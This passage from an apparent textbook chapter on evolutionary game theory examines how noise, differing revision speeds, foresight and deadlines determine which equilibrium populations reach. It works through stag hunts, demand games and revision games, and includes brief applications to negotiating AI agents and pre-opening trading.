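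With $k = 1$, suppose everyone hunts stag until one hunter switches to hare by mistake. Each neighbor then sees one stag hunter and one hare hunter. Half is less than the two thirds required for stag, so both neighbors want to switch to hare, while the hunter who erred wants to switch back. Under one-at-a-time revision, a neighbor revises first with probability 2/3, which leaves two hare hunters side by side. Each has a hare-hunting neighbor and stays with hare, and the pair grows at both ends until hare has taken over the ring.

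New clusters of hare hunters appear all around the ring, so a longer ring doesn't take longer to switch to hare. With a 1 percent error rate, half of a large ring hunts hare after about ten revisions per hunter, compared with $10^{40}$ for 101 hunters who all meet each other. In general, the wait is of order $\varepsilon^{-k}$, regardless of the number of agents. Stag can't spread this way, because a hunter with one neighbor of each kind prefers hare.

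Suppose an even number of stag hunters on a ring all revise their strategies at the same time. If one hunter switches to hare by mistake, that hunter returns to stag at the next revision, just as the two neighbors switch to hare. Hare hunting spreads this way until every second hunter hunts hare, and from then on every hunter switches strategy at each revision. The whole ring hunts hare only after another error in the right place.

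The ring also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that unequal error rates can reverse the selection. Weidenholzer explains that reaching the risk-dominant equilibrium on a ring takes a fixed number of errors, while leaving it takes a number that grows with the population, so a large enough ring still selects it. The ring and the mixed population select the same equilibrium in two-strategy games, but they can select different ones when there are three strategies. A forecaster therefore can't always use the ring's speed to defend a prediction made for a mixed population.

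### Fast selection at moderate noise

Selection can also be fast when everyone meets everyone, if agents use logit response with enough noise. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, start the population at the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant and measure the advantage of the risk-dominant one by

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{loss from leaving the new equilibrium} - \text{loss from leaving the old one}}{\text{loss from leaving the old one}}.$$

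For a move from stag to hare this is $(2-1)/1 = 1$. Let $x$ be the share who hunt hare. In a large population that revises one at a time, $x$ follows

$$\dot{x} = f(x) - x, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[\beta(1-3x)]}.$$

With little noise, $f(x)$ equals $x$ at three points, and the population stops at the lowest, where nearly everyone plays stag. More noise raises the lower part of the curve until the two lower points merge and vanish. With no resting point left near stag, a population of any size moves to hare.

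Kreindler and Young measure noise by the initial error rate, which is the error rate when everyone else still uses the old strategy. In the stag hunt, the threshold for fast selection is about 4.3 percent. Below that, the wait grows exponentially with population size. At 5 percent, half of a large population hunts hare after about 13 revisions per hunter, and 90 percent do after about 15. Above roughly 12 percent, selection is fast for any positive $\alpha$.

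The type of error matters as much as its frequency. Under logit response, errors become more common as hare spreads, because hunting hare by mistake then sacrifices less payoff. If the error rate stayed at 5 percent regardless of the payoff lost, a large mixed population would hover around 5 percent hare and practically never reach the one third it needs to switch to hare. Small samples can help it switch, because a hunter who looks at only two others prefers hare if either of them hunts it. Kreindler and Young show that small samples combined with constant errors can produce a smooth response much like logit.

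A later paper, Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, gives bounds for agents who respond only to their neighbors, whatever the network looks like. If the initial error rate is at least 5 percent and $\alpha$ is above 0.83, the expected wait until half the population has switched has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size. For networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors, the limit is

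$$\frac{0.42}{\mu} \text{ revisions per agent}.$$

$\mu$ is how far the highest convex curve that never rises above $f$ lies above 1/2 at $x = 1/2$. Using this curve allows for the least helpful distribution of switchers among the agents' neighborhoods. In the stag hunt at a 5 percent initial error rate, $\mu$ is about 0.0055, so the wait is at most about 76 revisions per hunter. A fully mixed population takes 13, well within this limit.

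When agents have different numbers of neighbors, the limit rises to $1/\mu$, and the measure of how far the new strategy has spread gives more weight to well-connected agents. Kreindler and Young apply this limit to a communication technology twice as good as the old one, which also has $\alpha = 1$. If people reconsider once a week and initially make the best choice nine times out of ten, the technology becomes widespread in less than seven months on any network. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of limit to directed networks, in which one agent may respond to another who doesn't respond back.

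### Choosing the forecast

A forecaster can now choose between the equilibrium whose basin contains the starting point and the stochastically stable one. Let $T$ be the expected time to leave the starting basin, found by multiplying the revisions needed per agent by the time between an agent's revisions. Let $L$ be the time over which the forecast must hold. When errors are rare, the population returns to its equilibrium many times before it escapes, so the chance of escape is about the same in every period. The probability that it has left by time $L$ is therefore roughly

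$$1 - e^{-L/T}.$$

If $L$ is less than a twentieth of $T$, this probability is below 5 percent, and the forecast should be the starting basin's equilibrium. If $L$ is more than three times $T$, the probability is above 95 percent, and with two equilibria the forecast should be the stochastically stable one, provided the population takes much longer than $L$ to return to the starting basin. Between these limits, it's better to report the probability than to name one equilibrium. If noise is high enough to remove the starting basin, as in Kreindler and Young's fast cases, the population should reach the risk-dominant equilibrium after some tens of revisions per agent.

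The condition about coming back matters because a population that leaves one equilibrium quickly may leave the next one quickly too. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Fudenberg, Imhof and Ellison, 2019) includes this condition in its definition of fast convergence, which requires a population to reach a set of states quickly and leave it slowly.

Suppose the eleven hunters start at all-stag and revise daily, and we want to forecast what they will be hunting in ten years. With a 1 percent error rate, $T$ is 360 years and the chance that they will have left all-stag by then is about 3 percent, so the forecast is stag. With a 5 percent error rate, $T$ is 330 days and they will almost certainly have left. Returning to stag would take them around 6,000 years, so the forecast is hare. If we know only that the error rate lies between 1 and 5 percent, we can't choose between these forecasts,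 and we should measure the rate before refining any other part of the model.

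## When one group revises faster than another

The stag hunters all revise at the same rate, and they all earn more if they coordinate on stag. But when two groups have to divide something between them, each prefers the equilibrium that gives it the larger share. If one group adapts faster, the difference in speed can decide which equilibrium they reach.

### A demand game with a slow side

Members of two groups meet in pairs, one from each group, to divide 10 units. Each demands High or Low, and the two amounts add up to 10. If both demand High, neither gets anything. Otherwise both get what they demanded. With demands of 6 and 4, the payoffs are:

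| Your demand | The other demands High | The other demands Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 6 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |

The game has two strict equilibria. In each, one group always demands High and the other always demands Low.

Write $H$ and $L$ for the two demands, and let $p$ be the share of the other group that demands High. Low always pays $L$, while High pays $H(1-p)$ on average, so High is the better choice only if

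$$p < t = 1 - \frac{L}{H}.$$

The threshold $t$ is 1/3 for demands of 6 and 4, and 8/9 for demands of 9 and 1.

Now suppose one group revises so rarely that it looks frozen to the other. The fast group adapts first. If more than $t$ of the slow group demands High, everyone in the fast group switches to Low. High then pays more for the slow group, whose members all move to High as they get round to revising. If less than $t$ of the slow group demands High, the fast group takes High and the slow group ends up with Low. When the slow group's initial share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it therefore ends with High with probability

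$$1 - t = \frac{L}{H}.$$

This is 2/3 for demands of 6 and 4, but 1/9 for demands of 9 and 1. At equal speeds it is 1/2 in both games, by symmetry.

The difference in speed doesn't have to be extreme. The next table assumes large groups whose members choose a best response whenever their Poisson clocks ring, with both initial shares drawn at random:

| The fast group revises | Slow group gets High, demands 6 and 4 | Slow group gets High, demands 9 and 1 |
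|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as often | 60% | 22% |
| Three times as often | 63% | 17% |
| Ten times as often | 66% | 13% |
| The slow group is frozen | 67% | 11% |

Speed matters only when both groups want to move in the same direction. If more than $t$ of each group demands High, both want to switch to Low. The fast group usually switches first, and the slow group keeps High. If less than $t$ of each group demands High, both want to switch to High, and the fast group usually does so first. With demands of 6 and 4, the first situation covers 4/9 of all starting points and the second covers 1/9. With demands of 9 and 1, the first covers 1/81 and the second covers 64/81. Being slow therefore helps a group when the smaller share is more than half the larger one, and hurts it when the smaller share is less than half.

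A frozen group's chance of ending with High also depends on the payoff from a clash. If both players get $d$ instead of nothing when they both demand High, that chance becomes $(L-d)/(H-d)$. Suppose the demands are 9 and 1 and each player loses 10 in a clash, so $d = -10$. The frozen group's chance then rises from 11 percent to 58 percent, because the fast group has more reason to avoid a clash.

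When whole groups revise at once, a difference in speed can also end a cycle. Suppose everybody starts with High and revises at every moment. They all switch to Low, then all switch back to High, and half of all meetings end in a clash. If one group revises only at every second moment, the cycle stops, but which group gains depends on whether the slow group revises at the first moment. If it doesn't, the fast group switches to Low and the slow group keeps High. If it does, both groups switch to Low, and at the next moment the fast group alone switches to High.

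### The Red King effect

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, modeled mutualisms, where both species benefit from cooperating but each does better with a larger share of the benefits. In their model, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to gain a disproportionate share. Biologists usually expect fast evolution to be an advantage, as it is under the Red Queen hypothesis, where hosts and parasites are in an arms race and the species that adapts faster stays ahead.

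Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, restate the model. Members of two species meet, and each is either selfish or generous. When a selfish individual meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two selfish individuals get nothing, and two generous ones get $k$ each, where $k$ is at least 0 and below 2. Each species follows the replicator dynamic at its own rate. The slow species' preferred equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction if $k$ is above 1 and the smaller one if $k$ is below 1.

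The frozen-group argument gives the same condition. If the slow species is treated as frozen, the fast species becomes generous when more than $(2-k)/(3-k)$ of the slow species is selfish. The slow species therefore ends up with the larger payoff from a fraction $1/(3-k)$ of starting points, which is 2/3 at $k = 3/2$ and 2/5 at $k = 1/2$. At $k = 1$ the model is a demand game with demands of 2 and 1, and speed makes no difference.

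At $k = 3/2$, the payoff difference between selfish and generous is always a quarter of the difference between High and Low in the game with demands of 6 and 4. The two games therefore have identical basins under the replicator dynamic. If one species evolves eight times as fast as the other, the slow one gets the larger payoff from about 60 percent of starting points. Slowing it further raises this share towards two thirds.

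The slower species' advantage can disappear when more individuals interact at once. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, studied groups in which one generous member is enough to produce a benefit for everyone, and generous members split the cost. The species are balanced when 2/3 of each is generous with two players, but only 6.3 percent with 20. Even if 90 percent of the other species is selfish, a group of 19 partners contains at least one generous individual about 86 percent of the time, so an individual has little need to be generous. From most starting points both species then become more selfish, and the faster one does so first. With an eightfold difference in speed, the fast species gained from most starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards for cooperation,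 unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also change which speed is favored.

### When errors can undo the first outcome

The basins show only where each group first settles. Once errors have moved the groups between equilibria many times, the advantage of being slow or fast may change.

Veller and colleagues studied this with two populations of finite size, in which one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another. They varied four things that can make a population evolve slowly, and measured which population was ahead after 50 generations and after 50,000:

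| Why the population is slow | $k = 3/2$, early | $k = 3/2$, late | $k = 1/2$, early | $k = 1/2$, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer generations | helps | no effect | hurts | no effect |
| Weaker selection | helps | hurts | hurts | helps |
| Smaller population | helps | hurts | hurts | helps |
| Fewer mutations | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Generation time is the biological counterpart of the update rate. It stops mattering in the long run because a population that changes more often is more likely to make the move into a new equilibrium but also more likely to make the move out of the old one, and these effects cancel. Update rates also cancel in the demand game under one-at-a-time logit response, as they do in any potential game. Since the game's potential function has equal peaks at the two equilibria, neither group has a long-run advantage.

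Selection strength is closer to precision, since it sets how much payoffs affect which strategies spread. At $k = 1.5$, populations usually pass from one equilibrium to the other through the state where both species are generous. This requires the species with the larger payoff to drift from selfish to generous, which is more likely under weak selection, so a weakly selected species loses its good equilibrium more easily. At $k = 0.5$, the usual route goes through the state where both are selfish, so a weakly selected species escapes its bad equilibrium more easily. With populations of 100, raising one species' selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of its time in the good equilibrium to its time in the bad one by 35 percent at $k = 1.5$ and reduced it by 30 percent at $k = 0.8$.

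For populations of 50, the late results applied after about 1,000 to 10,000 generations. When selection is strong, this time grows exponentially with population size, as in the stag hunt, so the early result is the better forecast for large populations.

### Minorities in bargaining

Group size alone can create a difference in speed. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) starts from an observation by the philosopher Justin Bruner. If people meet at random and 90 percent are in the majority, a minority member meets the majority in about nine of every ten encounters, while a majority member meets the minority in about one of ten. The minority therefore learns how to deal with the other group faster.

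Bruner showed that this can leave minorities with the smaller share even if the two groups have the same preferences and abilities. The result depends on the update rule. It holds under the replicator and logit dynamics, among others, because strategies there spread faster when they make a bigger difference to payoffs, and how one treats a rarely met group makes little difference. It fails under myopic best response, where both groups adapt at the same rate whatever their sizes. (The same dependence on payoffs can create speed differences within one population. Zusai (2018), in *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, shows that when agents with more to gain switch faster, two populations with the same share using each strategy can reach different equilibria, depending on which agents use which.)

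O'Connor tested the idea with agents that choose best responses to their own memories. Each agent remembers the last few demands it met from each group, so a minority member's memory of the majority fills up sooner than a majority member's memory of the minority. Agents can demand Low, High or half of the 10 units. In 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, a larger majority was more likely to end up with the High demand when Low was 3, 4 or 4.5. When Low was 4.5, the majority was nearly certain to get High at some majority sizes. When Low was 1 or 2, the minority had a smaller advantage, because the groups usually settled on equal shares.

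The minority's initial payoffs may explain why the advantage moved from one group to the other between $L = 2$ and $L = 3$. If the majority starts with all three demands equally common, the minority gets $L$ from demanding Low and an average of $(10-L)/3$ from demanding High. Low is better than High only if $L$ is above 2.5.

The most serious weakness of these results as predictions is that they depend on the starting point. The figures of 2/3 and 1/9 assume that every initial share is equally likely. If about half the slow group is certain to demand High at the start, the group always gets High when the demands are 6 and 4, and never when they are 9 and 1. O'Connor saw the same problem in an earlier version of the memory model, which filled the agents' memories with random demands before the first round. These demands could favor High or Low, and the minority would quickly adapt to them.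 O'Connor's agents instead start with empty memories and choose randomly.

Real groups seldom start that way. O'Connor also ran simulations in which agents with no experience of the other group sometimes demand High out of suspicion. With a 90 percent majority and a Low demand of 3, the majority's chance of getting High rose from 20 percent to about 85 percent as suspicion increased. Existing norms that favor the majority had a similar effect. Both changes create more starting points at which the minority faces High demands, and the minority then learns to demand Low before the majority does. With a Low demand of 2, either change turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage.

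Risk aversion works in the same direction because it makes a small but certain share more attractive. O'Connor uses the utility function $3\ln(x+1)$ for a share of $x$. In the two-demand game, this raises a frozen group's chance of getting High from 67 to 83 percent for demands of 6 and 4, and from 11 to 30 percent for demands of 9 and 1. Risk-seeking agents would lower these chances.

Memory length can affect the long run in a way that the update rate doesn't. Suppose members of group A respond to a sample of 20 recent rounds and members of group B to a sample of 10. Each side can demand 6 (High) or 4 (Low), and all errors are equally likely. If A has High, dislodging it takes at least seven errors, either mistaken High demands by B (over a third of A's sample) or mistaken Low demands by A (over two thirds of B's). If B has High, four mistaken High demands by A are enough. Rare errors therefore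 select the equilibrium that favors the group with the longer memory. With demands of 9 and 1, however, it takes two errors to dislodge A and three to dislodge B, so the group with the shorter memory gets High.

O'Connor recounts a theorem by Young (1993) showing that when bargainers can choose among many finely spaced demands, the group with the shorter memory always does worse. This is probably because bargains shift in small steps, and a slightly smaller demand yields almost as much as the current one. O'Connor also reports that Gallo (2014) found a similar effect for groups with fewer connections and supported it with an experiment in which such groups did worse on average. This is evidence about the effect of information, and doesn't show that minority size alone causes unequal bargains among people.

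### Learning on two timescales

The faster group tracks its best response to the slower group's current strategies. In learning theory's precise version of this idea, the players revise equally often but have different learning rates.

Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, consider players who see only their own payoffs. Each player $i$ keeps value estimates $Q_i(a)$, as in Q-learning, and chooses actions with probabilities $\pi_i$. After round $n$, it updates both:

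$$Q_i(a) \leftarrow Q_i(a) + \mu_n\,[r - Q_i(a)], \qquad \pi_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_n^i)\,\pi_i + \lambda_n^i\,B_i(Q_i),$$

where $r$ is the payoff and $B_i(Q_i)$ is a smooth best response to the estimates, such as logit response. With player 1 slow and player 2 fast, the step sizes must meet these conditions:

- For each sequence of steps, the sum is infinite, so learning never stalls short of its destination.
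- For each sequence, the sum of the squares is finite, so random noise eventually averages out.
- $\lambda_n^1/\lambda_n^2 \to 0$, so player 1 looks more and more like a fixed opponent to player 2.
- $\lambda_n^2/\mu_n \to 0$, so both players' estimates keep up with the changing strategies.

Steps of $1/n$ for player 1, $1/n^{0.8}$ for player 2 and $1/n^{0.6}$ for the estimates satisfy all four conditions. After a million rounds, player 1's steps are about a sixteenth as large as player 2's.

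Leslie and Collins prove that player 2's strategy then approaches its smooth best response to player 1's current strategy. Player 1's long-run behavior follows the equation

$$\dot{\pi}_1 = B_1(B_2(\pi_1)) - \pi_1.$$

When one player learns faster than the other, the players converge with probability one to an equilibrium in which they use smooth instead of exact best responses. This holds in two-player zero-sum games, in two-player games where both receive the same payoff, and in Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, where a winner gets 1 and everyone else gets nothing. If the players learn at equal rates and respond precisely, play in Shapley's game can approach a permanent cycle. A similar convergence result holds for a version of matching pennies with three or more players, if each player learns on a different timescale.

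With more than two players, these guarantees require the faster players to converge to a single point for each strategy of the slower ones, which can fail even when all players share the same payoff. A constant learning rate, like the one in the Q-learning algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues, violates the condition on squared learning rates, so the separation of speeds is at best approximate.

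The slow player resembles the leader in a game where one side moves first and the other responds. But a slow learner doesn't necessarily choose well as a leader. In the demand game with demands of 6 and 4, a leader who understood the follower would demand High from the start and always get it. A slow learner that demands High only 20 percent of the time faces an opponent that has already settled on High. High then pays it nothing and Low pays 4, so it moves further towards Low. To discover the advantage of leading, it would have to demand High more than a third of the time for long enough to see the opponent give way. (Deliberate commitment of this kind requires foresight, which the next section covers.)

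Evolution can produce such a leader without foresight if each slow individual has its own fast partners. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, model hosts that each interact with a separate population of fast-evolving symbionts. The symbionts adapt to their own host, so a host's success depends on how they respond to it. The outcome is the same as if the host moved first. Moving first benefits the host in mutualisms but harms it in antagonistic relationships, where the symbionts gain by responding to a fixed target.

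### AI agents that divide a surplus

None of these models was built for today's AI agents, so applying them here is inference. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate over how to split the gains from trade. One company retrains its agents twice a year, and the other's agents adjust their demands every day. With a gap this large, the slow agents are effectively fixed, and their behavior at release determines who gets the larger share. If the possible demands are 6 and 4 and fewer than a third of the slow agents demand 6, the fast agents will learn to demand 6. If the slow company then retrains its agents on the results of those negotiations, they will learn to accept 4.

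A forecaster would therefore need to know how often the slow agents demand the larger share at release, how fast each side revises, and the payoffs, including the payoff from a failed negotiation. When that payoff is low, $(L-d)/(H-d)$ can favor the slow side. If both companies release agents that insist on High and rarely retrain them, the clashes will continue until one company revises.

The effect of minority size may not carry over to AI agents. Every meeting between two groups involves one member of each, so both groups have the same total number of these meetings. A company that pools its agents' records can learn from all of them, even if they are rare for any one agent. If both companies do this, the minority no longer gathers experience faster, although a company may still give little weight to a rare kind of meeting in training. But pooled learning also means that a single software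 release can change every agent in a group at once. If both companies release on the same dates, their agents can cycle between clashing and all demanding Low.

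## When learners anticipate each other's next revision

The slow learner in the demand game never discovered that it could lead, because it responded only to what its opponent was doing at the time. A player with foresight also works out how the others will respond to its own next move. This matters most when players revise one at a time. A player who has just moved can't move again for a while. This delay commits it to the move, so the next player has to take the move as given. When everyone revises at once, nobody can commit this way, because the others choose before seeing the move.

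### Alternating moves

Two players each choose A or B. In every period, each gets 2 if both are at A, 1 if both are at B, and 0 otherwise. They take turns revising their choices, and a payoff one period away is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff now.

At (B, B), the player whose turn it is can stay and get 1 in every period. If it switches to A, it gets 0 for one period, until its partner follows, and 2 in every period after that. Switching is better if

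$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} > \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The partner would not carry out a threat to always stay at B, because once the first player is at A, the partner gets 0 by staying at B and 2 forever by moving to A.

When players move simultaneously, staying at B forever remains an equilibrium no matter how patient they are. A player who switches to A alone gets 0, and the other player has no reason to follow if it expects the first to switch straight back to B.

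Players must be more patient in a larger group. If $n$ players revise in rotation and get 2 only when all of them are at A, the first to switch waits $n-1$ periods for the reward, so $2\delta^{n-1}$ must exceed 1. For eleven players, $\delta$ must be above 0.933.

Lagunoff and Matsui (1997), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, proved a general version for perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best response after every possible history, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out. They assumed that all players have the same payoffs, up to a change of scale, and that no two players ever revise at the same time. If the players are patient enough, every perfect equilibrium reaches the profile with the highest payoffs and stays there. The theorem holds for any finite number of players, whether they revise in fixed turns or at random times set by Poisson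 clocks.

The main step, which Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) also give in the working-paper version, shows that players never leave the best profile. Let $v$ be the lowest average payoff that can follow (A, A) in a given equilibrium. The player to move can always stay, which gives 2 now and at least $v$ from the next period on. Hence

$$v \ge (1-\delta)\,2 + \delta v,$$

which means that $v$ is at least 2, the most anyone can get. The argument needs shared payoffs, because the same $v$ has to hold for whichever player moves next. If the players' interests differed, one might be able to punish the other at a smaller cost to itself.

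### Folk theorems for asynchronous games

In ordinary repeated games, folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. Dutta (1995) proved a folk theorem that also applies to alternating moves. *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) covers games in which any subset of players may revise in a given period. Its theorem requires that no player's payoffs be a rescaled copy of another's, and that everyone get a turn within a bounded number of periods (or, if turns are random, within a finite number on average).

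If one player's payoff at (B, B) changes from 1 to 1.01, the two players' payoffs are no longer equivalent, and players who are patient enough can stay at B forever in a perfect equilibrium. In Yoon's construction, the others punish anyone who deviates and then reward those who took part. A deviator may get another turn before everyone has joined the punishment, so each further deviation at that stage makes the punishment longer.

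The uniqueness theorem therefore seems to apply to almost no games. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001) replied in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?* that this conclusion depends on what one holds fixed. Folk theorems fix the payoffs and let $\delta$ approach 1. If one instead fixes a $\delta$ close to 1, every game with payoffs close enough to those of a pure coordination game has only equilibria with nearly the maximum payoff. A forecaster works with one $\delta$ and one set of payoffs, so the uniqueness theorem is the better guide when the payoffs are almost identical and the players aren't extraordinarily patient.

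### How patient the players must be

Stag hunters agree on which equilibrium is best, but their payoffs differ when they are mismatched, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover them. Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, analyze such games for two players whose Poisson clocks ring at rate $\lambda$ and who discount the future at rate $r$. They mostly consider Markov strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on what the other is doing now. Let

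$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}.$$

This is the weight a player gives to what happens after its partner's next revision, and the time before that gets weight $1-\kappa$. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the stag hunt's payoffs as before, every Markov equilibrium ends at stag exactly when

$$\frac{a-c}{d-b} > \kappa > \frac{d-b}{a-b}.$$

The right-hand inequality means that a hare hunter is willing to switch to stag first. The left-hand one means that a stag hunter keeps hunting stag for now, even if it expects its partner to switch to hare for good at the next revision.

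In the game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the condition is $2 > \kappa > 1/2$, so players end at A whenever their revision rate exceeds their discount rate. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, both bounds are 1/2, so no $\kappa$ satisfies the condition. Hunters with $\kappa$ below 1/2 are too impatient to give up 2 now for 4 later. With $\kappa$ above 1/2, they can remain at hare because each expects the other to abandon stag and wants to leave first.

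For very patient players, the condition reduces to risk dominance. For larger groups, Ambrus and Ishii sum stag's payoff advantage across every possible number of other stag hunters, and patient players are sure to end at stag if the total is positive. For the eleven hunters the total is −5.5, so foresight doesn't guarantee stag there either. Stag is still possible, since there is always an equilibrium in which the group stays at stag once it gets there.

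Moderately patient players can be more certain to reach the better equilibrium than extremely patient ones. Suppose A pays 1 to each player if both choose it, a player who chooses A alone loses 1.1, and every other payoff is 0. B is risk-dominant, yet the players are sure to end at A if their discount rate is between 10 and 91 percent of their revision rate. If they are more patient than that, fear of being left alone at A can keep them at B. Lagunoff and Matsui found a similar middle range of patience in alternating-move games where every profile but the best pays fairly badly.

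### Revision games with a deadline

A deadline limits punishment, because nobody can punish after it. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies revision games, in which two players prepare strategies before a deadline. Each player can revise its strategy at random times set by its own Poisson clock. Each sees the other's prepared strategy, and only the strategies in place at the deadline determine the payoffs.

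Consider first games of common interest, where one profile pays both players strictly more than any other. Calcagno and colleagues prove that with enough time before the deadline, the players almost certainly end at that profile in every perfect equilibrium, even if it isn't risk-dominant. For two stag hunters, the argument runs backward from the deadline:

1. If both have prepared stag, neither changes. A hunter who switched to hare might not get another revision, and would then end with at most 3 instead of 4.
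2. A hunter whose partner has prepared stag therefore prepares stag too, at the first opportunity.
3. A hunter who prepares stag early can count on its partner to follow, unless the partner's clock fails to ring before the deadline.

Going first pays only if enough time is left. Suppose each hunter revises once a day on average, both have prepared hare, and one of them now has a chance to switch. Close to the deadline, whichever hunter revises next will match the other, so a mismatched pair ends at stag or hare with equal probability. If neither revises, the one who prepared stag gets nothing. With $t$ days left, switching to stag is therefore worth

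$$3\,(1 - e^{-2t}),$$

compared with 2 from staying. Switching is better when more than about 13 hours remain. A pair that starts at hare two days before the deadline ends at stag 71 percent of the time, and a pair that starts five days before does so 98 percent of the time. Myopic hunters would stay at hare throughout.

With three or more players, the result also requires similar preferences. A player who has moved early may need several others to follow, and may prefer to retreat before one of them does. To measure the difference in preferences, Calcagno and colleagues express each player's loss at a profile as a share of the most that player could lose, and let $K$ be the largest ratio between two players' losses at the same profile. If all $n$ players revise equally often, their theorem requires

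$$K < \frac{n-1}{n-2}.$$

For the eleven hunters, $K$ is 2.5 and the limit is 1.11, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Opposed interests

In the demand game with demands of 6 and 4, let player 1 revise once a day on average and player 2 twice a day, and suppose both have prepared High. Just before the deadline, either would give in if it could, since Low pays 4 and a clash pays nothing. With more time left, a player can hold out in the hope that the other revises first. Player 1 is indifferent between the two when

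$$\left(1-e^{-3t}\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6\right) = 4,$$

which is about 11 hours before the deadline. Player 2 is more likely to be the one who revises first, so for it the weights on 4 and 6 are the other way round, and it is indifferent about 16 hours before the deadline.

Between those two times, only player 2 would give in. Player 2 can foresee this, so it also gives in at every earlier opportunity once player 1 has prepared High. If the preparation phase is long enough, the slower player almost certainly gets High.

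The slower player also wins with demands of 9 and 1, even though slowness was a handicap there for myopic groups. If both players revise equally often, a player who gets 1 from a clash instead of 0 wins because they can hold out longer. When revision rates and payoffs are both equal, the game has several equilibria and the theorem makes no prediction.

Without a deadline, one player can still prevail if both are moderately patient. In an example from *Asynchronous Choice in Battle of the Sexes Games* (Ambrus and Ishii, 2011), each player gets 4 at its favorite equilibrium and 2 at the other. If each insists on its favorite, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −4. The revision rate equals the discount rate, so $\kappa$ is 1/2. Player 2 gives in because holding out is worth about 0, the average of −4 and 4, and giving in is worth 2. Player 1 can expect 2.5 from insisting, more than the 2 it gets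 at the other equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium therefore ends at player 1's favorite.

With Markov strategies, this outcome is certain if the discount rate is between one third of the revision rate and twice the revision rate. More patient players could both be willing to hold out, and less patient ones would stay at whichever equilibrium they were in. A player who prevails can also end up worse off than if nobody ever moved. If the pair starts at player 2's favorite, player 1 expects about 1.83 overall, compared with 2 if nobody ever moved, because its payoff is lower while the two are mismatched during the transition.

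Gensbittel, Lovo and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-sum revision games*, show that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a player benefits from revising more often relative to its opponent. In matching pennies with a distant deadline, a player who revises twice as often as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. More generally, in zero-sum games with two strategies per player and no pure equilibrium, the players first settle on a pair of strategies and start switching in response to each other only near the deadline. Gensbittel and colleagues compare this to stock markets, where traders submit and change most of their pre-opening orders in the last five minutes.

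### What fails without each assumption

Calcagno and colleagues assume random revision times and identify observability and asynchronicity as crucial. They also require a finite number of strategies and strict incentives. Kamada and Kandori (2010) found that with a continuous range of strategies, a preparation phase can instead add cooperative outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game.

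Random revision times make a preparation binding because any revision might be the last. If both players instead knew exactly when each would have its last turn, the player in the demand game whose last turn came first would choose High, and the other would have to respond with Low. How often either had revised before would no longer matter. If both were certain to revise together at the final moment, earlier preparations would not bind either player, and they would be playing the original game, with both its equilibria.

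If players can't see each other's preparations, they can't respond to them, and the possible outcomes are again those of the original game. Evidence from an experiment with people is consistent with this. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, used a game in which the lowest effort in a group limits what everyone earns, much like a stag hunt with several effort levels. Almost all groups reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium when members could see everyone's choices in real time. Seeing only immediate neighbors on a circle was no better than seeing nobody. In the same kind of game, Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, found that messages that gradually became binding raised payoffs more than nonbinding messages.

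If the players always revise together, they can repeat any equilibrium of the original game until the deadline, so the revisions don't single out one equilibrium. Calcagno and colleagues also prove that a little asynchronicity isn't enough to do so. In the stag hunt, suppose some revisions are shared and others are not, and a hunter can't tell which kind a given revision is. If more than a third of each hunter's revisions are shared, always preparing hare is an equilibrium, however far away the deadline is.

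Players must also be able to influence particular opponents. Calcagno and colleagues contrast their result with that of Matsui and Matsuyama (1995), who studied a large population of forward-looking, anonymous agents matched at random. That population reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium because no single agent's move changes what its future partners will do.

### AI systems that might meet these conditions

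Trading programs in a pre-opening session are the closest existing candidates for learners that anticipate each other's revisions. Calcagno and colleagues note that on exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext, traders can post, change and withdraw orders for half an hour before the market opens. Everyone sees the orders, and only those still posted at the opening are binding. AI agents negotiating a contract in a shared document could face similar rules if only the text in place at a fixed closing time were binding.

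The argument can still apply to software that revises very quickly, because revising a thousand times as often is equivalent to having a thousand times as long before the deadline. Shared timing is a bigger problem. If two companies run their agents on the same schedule, or a server collects all final changes in one batch, many revisions are effectively simultaneous and the inferior equilibrium can survive.

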